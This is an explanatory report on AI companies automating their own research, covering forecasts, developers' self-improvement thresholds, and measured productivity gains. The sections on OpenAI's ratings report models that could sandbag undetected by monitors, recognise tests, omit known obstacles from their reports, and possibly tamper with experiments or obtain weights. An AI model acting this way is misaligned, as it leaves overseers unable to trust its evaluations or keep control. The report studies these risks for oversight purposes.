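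However, the result is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each new model seems to be growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, two of the researchers who produced the result wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Predictions of the timing vary. Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility that companies could fully automate AI research within a few years. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, summarised in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99% automation around 2032. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The typical AI expert gave this a 20% chance, and the typical superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave it 8%. These forecasts came before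 most of the gains of 2026.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* adds a reason to be cautious about current measurements. As long as AI can do only part of the research, its gains may run out quickly, but that might not tell us much about AI that can do all of it.

### The sceptics' best case

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the idea in a well-known 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings as well as on the brain or program, so improving the program alone has a limited effect. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries, yet it has advanced at a fairly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

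The comparison with science is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but it leaves out that better AI would itself supply the extra researchers, whereas society had to train the extra scientists. The value of r is meant to indicate whether this is enough to overcome diminishing returns. Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to dismiss, since an AI's surroundings include chips, experiments and real-world data.

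Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. People and organisations take a long time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden economic change, but a weaker reason to doubt rapid progress at AI companies, whose staff adopt new models immediately and whose research happens mostly on computers. Progress might speed up sharply inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

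In 2026 the debate focused on Anthropic's figures on AI-written code. Commentators quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI* noted that writing code at an engineer's request is far from running a whole research programme. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, thought getting there would take longer than Anthropic expected, and Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Nathan Lambert had earlier raised a different objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, arguing that AI was getting better at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman at a few. His claim already looks doubtful for parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work on them.

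Barnett's objection is the most serious because a single severe shortage could stop an explosion, even if every other friction were overcome. A sceptic doesn't need to know which shortage it will be. But a shortage that appears only after several years' worth of progress in one year would come too late to reassure anyone worried about the speed.

AI could also speed up its own development without causing an explosion. Hyperdimensional cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that human-led research improves efficiency by about 400% a year at each company. Automated researchers might double that rate or raise it by only a fifth, if people have already found most of the worthwhile gains.

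### What researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and spoke to 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so previously, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

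Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people said it would make other dangers worse by speeding everything up, and in 17 they worried that society would fall behind. Six mentioned the concentration of power, and six mentioned the loss of jobs or of people's importance.

Worried interviewees were not necessarily certain, and sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, with 11 mentioning computing and five mentioning data. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

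Academics were more sceptical than people at the companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly and their leaders encouraged them to. One PhD student said that raising it in a university could make you look like "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed the disagreement to having seen the progress at first hand, while sceptics noted that the companies have investors to impress. People who already believe in fast progress are also more likely to join a frontier developer, so working there may not be what convinced them.

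These numbers aren't a reliable measure of what AI researchers in general believe. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and people with strong views were probably more likely to agree. Seven participants came from searches for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight from conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The remaining ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. All this probably raised the share who were worried, although Field and colleagues tried to include dissenters by asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. The gap between academics and company staff is also based on only nine academics and seven company staff.

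The analysis has weaknesses too. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude, Anthropic's model, classified people's positions for the charts. The paper also gives two different figures for how many people expected companies to increasingly keep their best research models for internal use. The abstract puts the number at 17 of 25, but the results section puts it at half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer. The questions may have differed slightly, but the lower figure is safer to quote.

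Participants disagreed about red lines, limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. Some thought an early limit would block useful work and a late one would be useless. Others doubted that anyone could check whether companies were obeying. A forecasting researcher pointed out that a limit has to be specific to be enforceable, but that a specific limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent.

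Transparency was much more popular. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured it, although the results identify only five who clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked. They suggested, among other things, requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, which Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider.

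## What level of self-improvement have companies said would require them to act?

OpenAI has said it would halt development if a model could fully automate AI research, or if AI progress ran at five times its 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. In 2025 both companies also set a lower threshold, for AI that does the work of junior or mid-career research staff, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its lower threshold. The companies set the thresholds, choose the tests and decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

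### How a threshold works

A capability threshold needs a defined ability, a test for it, and a promised response. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High, the lower of two self-improvement levels, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Nobody can measure that directly, so OpenAI gives the model research tasks, such as finding the bug in a failed experiment, and compares some of the scores with an "indicative" mark. If the model reaches High, OpenAI has to protect it with stronger security.

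A high score doesn't trigger the response automatically. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Deciding whether test results meet the definition also takes judgement, because the share of bugs a model fixes doesn't directly measure whether it is as useful as giving everyone in the company an extra engineer.

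OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Self-improvement qualifies indirectly, since faster research doesn't hurt anyone by itself. OpenAI is concerned that new abilities and dangers could appear faster than its staff can find and deal with them, and that people could lose control of the AI.

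OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, a beta version dated December 18, 2023 (AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, 2023), included self-improvement in a wider category called model autonomy, along with a model's ability to copy itself and to act for long periods without direction. Version 2, from April 2025, made self-improvement its own category because, OpenAI said, a rapid speed-up in AI progress would be hard to track and might be impossible to undo.

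### The thresholds compared

Anthropic (2023) released its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, three months before OpenAI released its own. Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. The table lists the main self-improvement thresholds in all three frameworks and the version in which each appeared.

| Developer and version | Ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
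| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), Critical | Fully automates AI research. The sign of this is either a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 (March 2025), lower level | Fully automates the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Stronger safeguards, and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own |
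| Anthropic, version 2.1 (March 2025), higher level | Dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Fits two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year | Risk reports cover all released models. Anthropic can pause development even when the policy doesn't require it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
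| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Even stronger security, and the same review |

OpenAI's Critical level is the only one in the table that requires a halt, and the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate. Google DeepMind's "substantially" is vaguer than a factor of two or five, which gives the company more freedom to decide whether it has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's automation level is more concrete, because a manager can at least ask whether AI could replace a particular team.

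Some developers set no threshold for self-improvement. Meta's February 2025 framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not self-improvement. OpenAI drew on that framework when choosing its criteria for which risks to track, but concluded that self-improvement met those criteria. Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework in August 2025 that covered malicious use and loss of control, but set no threshold for AI that does AI research.

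### How OpenAI rated its models

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets new laws and said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI was still rating models as High or Critical in November.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and judged that it fell short of High for self-improvement. It based the rating on five tests, which it describes in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

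- Debugging: the model looks for the causes of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which experienced researchers took hours or days to fix.
- Chip programming: it writes small, fast programs for OpenAI's own hardware.
- Pre-training: it tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model on a single chip.
- Post-training: it has five hours and one chip to improve an existing small model at a task such as mathematics.
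- Machine learning competitions: it builds and trains models for 72 problems.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, which would be 32 of the 41 bugs. This was below the indicative mark for High, which OpenAI didn't disclose. OpenAI regards debugging as an early sign of research ability because an unnoticed bug can waste a lot of computing power, and finding it mostly means searching through large amounts of code and records. The pre-training test is much less like the company's real work, and OpenAI notes that doing well on it doesn't show that a model could design and carry out a frontier training run.

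These tests were fairly new. OpenAI had dropped one older test because models were nearing the maximum score, and another because some of its problems turned out to be impossible under the test conditions. Both are good reasons, but changing tests makes it harder to see how quickly models are approaching the threshold.

Less than eleven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released the same day, stayed below that level. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, called the improvement on the small pre-training test "a huge jump" and thought the tests were good enough only together with what OpenAI's staff had learned from using the model. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model at this level,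 which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached it earlier.

OpenAI also described how such a model could cause harm from inside the company. It might change the results of an experiment, produce bad training data, or give researchers a misleading account of its work. Any of these could pass for ordinary work and weaken the safety measures for later models. It might also get hold of passwords or model weights. The concern about misleading accounts has some basis, since OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

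For a model rated High in self-improvement, the framework's main table requires only stronger security. A separate rule calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). OpenAI did more than this before widening internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems better, and built a central system, Control Room, that monitors models' work and can stop it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). thezvi thought these steps had some value but probably wouldn't be enough when it mattered most.

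A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it, at least when told to try. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's framework requires testers either to overcome sandbagging or to assume that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be. There is no evidence that either model sandbagged on the self-improvement tests, but a low score is becoming weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold.

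### What a halt might look like

No company has rated a model Critical for self-improvement. The closest precedent came in August 2026, when OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical for hacking. The framework requires the same halt for that rating.

OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The requirements included isolated test environments, limited network access and more monitoring. Paused work could resume once it complied. OpenAI then confirmed the Critical rating and released the model publicly on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

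If OpenAI followed the same course for self-improvement, a halt might be short and cover only part of the work, though the safeguards might take longer to develop. A company can reduce the danger of hacking by making a released model refuse certain requests and by monitoring users, but most of the danger from self-improvement arises inside the company, where researchers want the model to do the work that makes it dangerous.

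### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Under the original version, it tested whether models could complete tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The tests were supposed to leave a safety margin, so that a model wouldn't pass a threshold before the next round of testing. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests hadn't been designed to establish this margin, because nobody could predict confidently enough how quickly models' abilities would grow. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The new policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing.

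In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into the two levels in the table. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, because Anthropic did some of the work the threshold would have required without first settling whether the model had reached it.

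Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. This version introduced a published plan with safety goals and regular reports that estimate the combined risk from all of Anthropic's released models. It described the threshold for AI research as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI as a whole becomes more capable or doubling how much each researcher gets done. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the first. It also made clear that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to ask for outside reviews of the risk reports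 and to approve the reviewers.

### Why twice the productivity is not twice the progress

Anthropic's two possible meanings differ greatly. Suppose people spend one week planning an experiment and writing the code, and the chips then take two weeks to run it. If AI makes the people twice as fast, the project takes two and a half weeks instead of three, so research moves only 20% faster. Even if the people's part took no time, the project would still take two weeks.

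This example is too pessimistic in one way, because faster researchers can also find better uses for the chips. Ho and Whitfill's formula allows for this. If the number of chips stays the same, research effort grows with the cube root of researchers' productivity:

| Researchers' productivity | Research effort on the same chips |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 4 times | 1.59 times |
| 8 times | 2 times |
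| 125 times | 5 times |

Under this formula, researchers would have to become eight times as productive to double the pace of research, and 125 times as productive to reach OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. The true figures could be much lower or higher, depending on how easily researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Some progress also comes from training larger models on more chips, which faster research doesn't directly speed up. If half of all progress came from this, a 26% increase in the pace of research would raise the overall pace of progress by only 13%.

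Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. That would have passed a threshold of doubled productivity, but it is still well short of the doubling of progress that Anthropic chose instead, at least by this formula.

### How much progress would pass before OpenAI's alarm

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticises OpenAI's Critical level. It focuses on the fivefold speed-up because, it argues, by the time a "superhuman research-scientist agent" exists it would be too late to act on the warning.

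OpenAI doesn't say how long "several months" is, and the post assumes six. At five times the 2024 pace, six months of work produces two and a half years of progress. The post says roughly three years, which would be right if, for example, the pace had first risen steadily from normal to fivefold over two months, adding about six months of progress. If "several" means three months, the fivefold pace would produce only 15 months of progress, and if it means nine, almost four years.

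OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to its model o3 as an example of a generational improvement. At five times the speed, that step would take four weeks, so six months would allow six and a half such steps. The post adds that the pace probably wouldn't stop at fivefold while OpenAI waited for confirmation.

The post contrasts this with Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up. If both companies wait for the full period they describe, Anthropic would act after two years' worth of progress in one year, and OpenAI after two and a half years' worth in six months, so the total amounts of progress are similar. But a lower speed leaves more time to respond. In a month spent deciding what to do, AI would make two months of normal progress at Anthropic's threshold and five at OpenAI's. The factors of two and five aren't strictly comparable, because the companies measure against different periods,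 and progress in 2024 may have been faster than the average for 2018 to 2024.

The post also argues that nobody could tell whether the threshold had been reached. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one model release with another. The post cites Epoch AI's estimate that pre-training efficiency doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that a fivefold speed-up might be undetectable given this uncertainty. That is probably too strong, because the ends of the range differ by only about a factor of three. But Epoch AI's estimate draws on years of data, whereas OpenAI would have to detect the change within months.

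OpenAI's later publications support the complaint about measurement. The table of contents in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has headings for tests of Critical-level biological and hacking abilities. For self-improvement, it has headings for tests of the High level and for additional "informational" assessments, but none for tests of the Critical level.

The post also objects that OpenAI does its own testing for self-improvement. According to the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside organisation had tested. The same was true for GPT-6 Astra. The outside testers SecureBio and Irregular examined biology and hacking, but only OpenAI ran the self-improvement tests.

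The post proposes halting development once a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches two months, which is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An independent body would decide whether a model had reached the limit. This limit would be clearer than OpenAI's definition and could take effect before progress had sped up. But testers would need a set of tasks that take skilled people two months each, which would be slow and expensive to create. A model might also complete such tasks without being able to run a research programme, so the limit could halt development too early.

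One reader replied that developers should stop immediately, since each new model makes a later pause harder. The author agreed that this would be ideal, but thought a future limit was easier to accept politically. OpenAI partly addresses this in its framework, where High is meant as the early warning. OpenAI wrote that by the time a model reaches High, the company should already have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for Critical. Whether OpenAI has made that progress by late 2026 matters more than the exact wording of the Critical threshold.

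### Do companies move the line as they approach it?

Anthropic's timing looks suspicious. It admitted it was struggling to rule out the lower threshold, and two weeks later introduced a policy defining the threshold by the pace of progress. Doubling the pace is a much higher bar than automating a junior researcher's job, so a model close to the old threshold could be far from the new one. When readers found the new wording ambiguous, Anthropic confirmed the interpretation that would be harder for a model to meet.

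Anthropic's stated reason for being dissatisfied with the old threshold is believable. When AI does most of a junior researcher's work but fails at odd points, whether it has "fully automated" the job is a matter of opinion. But the pace of AI progress is no easier to measure. Even the rate of efficiency progress, which is just one part of it, is very uncertain. The new threshold probably better describes what people fear, but applying it still requires subjective judgement.

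Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its policy and volunteered the information about its late tests, which a company that simply wanted to hide its changes would not have done. Some changes made the policy stricter or more specific, including the 2025 split into two levels and the 2026 provision for outside reviews.

OpenAI kept its definitions and declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, which is evidence that companies won't always find a way to stay below their thresholds. thezvi, who often criticizes OpenAI, praised it for admitting this "rather than dodging". He also noticed that on launch day OpenAI changed a passage about self-improvement to say that a development it had presented as coming might happen someday, though he didn't think the change mattered much.

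But the admission had little effect on OpenAI. A High rating requires stronger security, and OpenAI had already tightened security for its Astra models because of their hacking abilities, so it could release GPT-6.2 Astra on schedule. A Critical rating for self-improvement would require OpenAI to halt development, perhaps while competitors carried on, so it would have a much stronger reason to interpret vague wording in its own favour.

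The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the last condition.

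## How much of their own research do the companies say AI now does, and has anyone outside checked?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. OpenAI gives no overall share, but estimates that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The most extensive outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. However, Anthropic supplied the data and removed most of the strongest evidence from the published version.

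### Anthropic's figures

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted lines of code, and the true share may be higher, because its system misses some of Claude's lines and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that other software generated. By November the share had passed 90%, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

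The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In March, it polled 130 people across its research teams. The median answer was that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

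Anthropic also tests how well Claude can carry out research. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so this doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The test is more useful for comparing one model with the next.

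In the weak-supervision experiment, Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap and two researchers closed 23%. But the agents spent 800 cumulative hours on it, while two people working normal hours for a week would spend about 80. Because the agents had about ten times as much working time, the result is weak evidence of who would do better with equal time.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest what to do next. Another Claude model, which had access to the rest of the session, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

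These were moments when the person had chosen badly, so winning was easier than usual. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind of moment is, but if one decision in ten were bad, a model with these results would beat the person about 24% of the time overall. The low score on the second set suggests that the AI judge wasn't simply favouring choices made by AI.

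In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. That share was rated level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level request. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was fully autonomous.

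About two-thirds of Anthropic's work must therefore be at level 3, just below the level that counts as AI leading. Small changes in how Anthropic tells the two levels apart could change the 26% figure a lot, though the rise since February is probably real.

### OpenAI's figures

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its target of building an automated research intern by that month. It used the term to mean a system that does clearly specified research under human direction and can take on tasks that would occupy a skilled researcher for several days.

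OpenAI also reported how much its researchers use agents, measured in agent-workdays (eight hours of running time for one agent) and in what that use would cost at OpenAI's public prices. In November it published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays for each human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents | More than $600 | $2,400 |
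| Daily use at the 90th percentile of researchers | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |

Agents still often needed help from people. In the six months before the September report, someone stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

In the November update, OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded without help on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

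These numbers make the research intern look less impressive. If agents fail at most tasks that take a person a working day, they probably fail more often at tasks that take several days. OpenAI can fairly say it met the target, because its definition allows for human direction and doesn't set a minimum success rate. But an employer would expect more reliable work from a human intern.

OpenAI used AI to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the September analysis. Leaving them out could raise the success rate if agents do worse on work that is hard to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

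OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the November update. Researchers in post-training and safety said people had come up with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. In pre-training, some researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. The article also reports OpenAI's estimate that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's estimate, for the period since late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, a difference far smaller than the growth in the use of agents.

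### Why more code and more agent hours don't mean faster progress

An engineer can merge eight times as much code without getting eight times as much done. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and so produce twice as much code. For an eightfold increase, either coding used to take at least seven-eighths of their time, AI sped up the rest of their work too, or they now write more code for each project.

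Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase suggests AI has more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher achieves. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. One commenter on his post said AI had made it cheaper to test product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

Some of the extra code is useful work that people would never have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably not have had an engineer spend four years on those errors, so the work was worth less to the company than the estimate suggests. People also have to review the new code, and Anthropic says this has become a bottleneck. In a study of public software projects, METR found that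 their maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests.

Agent hours are an even worse measure of progress than lines of code. An agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds a full agent-workday to OpenAI's total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents produced more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but OpenAI had measured only how long the agents ran. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* cites OpenAI figures showing that the amount of text agents produce for a typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August, but research obviously didn't speed up that much.

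People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them, which weakens survey evidence. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced software developers to list real tasks, then randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, as described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping, but it doesn't show that AI slows people down now, because the models were much weaker than today's.

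When Anthropic first published the fourfold estimate, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. The post also suggested that Anthropic either state what its leaders believed or admit the survey wasn't very meaningful. Anthropic later referred readers to a system card for details of the method.

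OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what their team would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, which is a better question because it involves a trade-off. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with 60% of its people and these agents does as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is rough, because cutting 40% of a team may reduce its output by less than 40%, and it isn't clear whether staff imagined falling back on older agents. Still, it is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated.

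### Tests by outsiders

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known outside measure of what AI can do. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, but METR didn't have enough long tasks to measure much beyond that.

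Anthropic describes these as tasks that models can "reliably" complete, which is misleading because a time horizon is based on a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50%, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A researcher who has to check every result might care more about the 27 minutes. The trend over time is more informative than any single value, and Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80%.

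Software tasks like these are a poor test of whether AI can choose good research problems. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's researchers still thought in November that they were better than AI at picking promising directions, though one doubted this would last long.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also checked some of Anthropic's claims from inside the company. In May 2026, it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

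Anthropic's case relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. By then it had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. METR also wrote a second review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the risk report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't made public.

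METR's November assessment was much larger. Over about 11 weeks, its researchers examined scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic progress, and internal staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

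METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI was mainly helping people work faster, rather than doing research on its own. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from continuing over the next year, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times when it received more detailed information.

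Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. Those using its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gathered these estimates from interviews and informal Slack polls, so they may be much too high. Even if they are right, they are compatible with a doubling of the pace. Under Ho and Whitfill's formula, in which a shortage of chips holds researchers back, a 12-fold gain in productivity raises research effort only about 2.3 times.

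Only someone with inside access could have found the full acceleration. The scores of newer, unreleased models make it hard to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace, though thezvi notes that it was possible to argue this from released models alone. He also says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

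In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research.

### How independent was the check?

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did not want confidential information to help other AI developers move faster. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, but not what Anthropic had removed.

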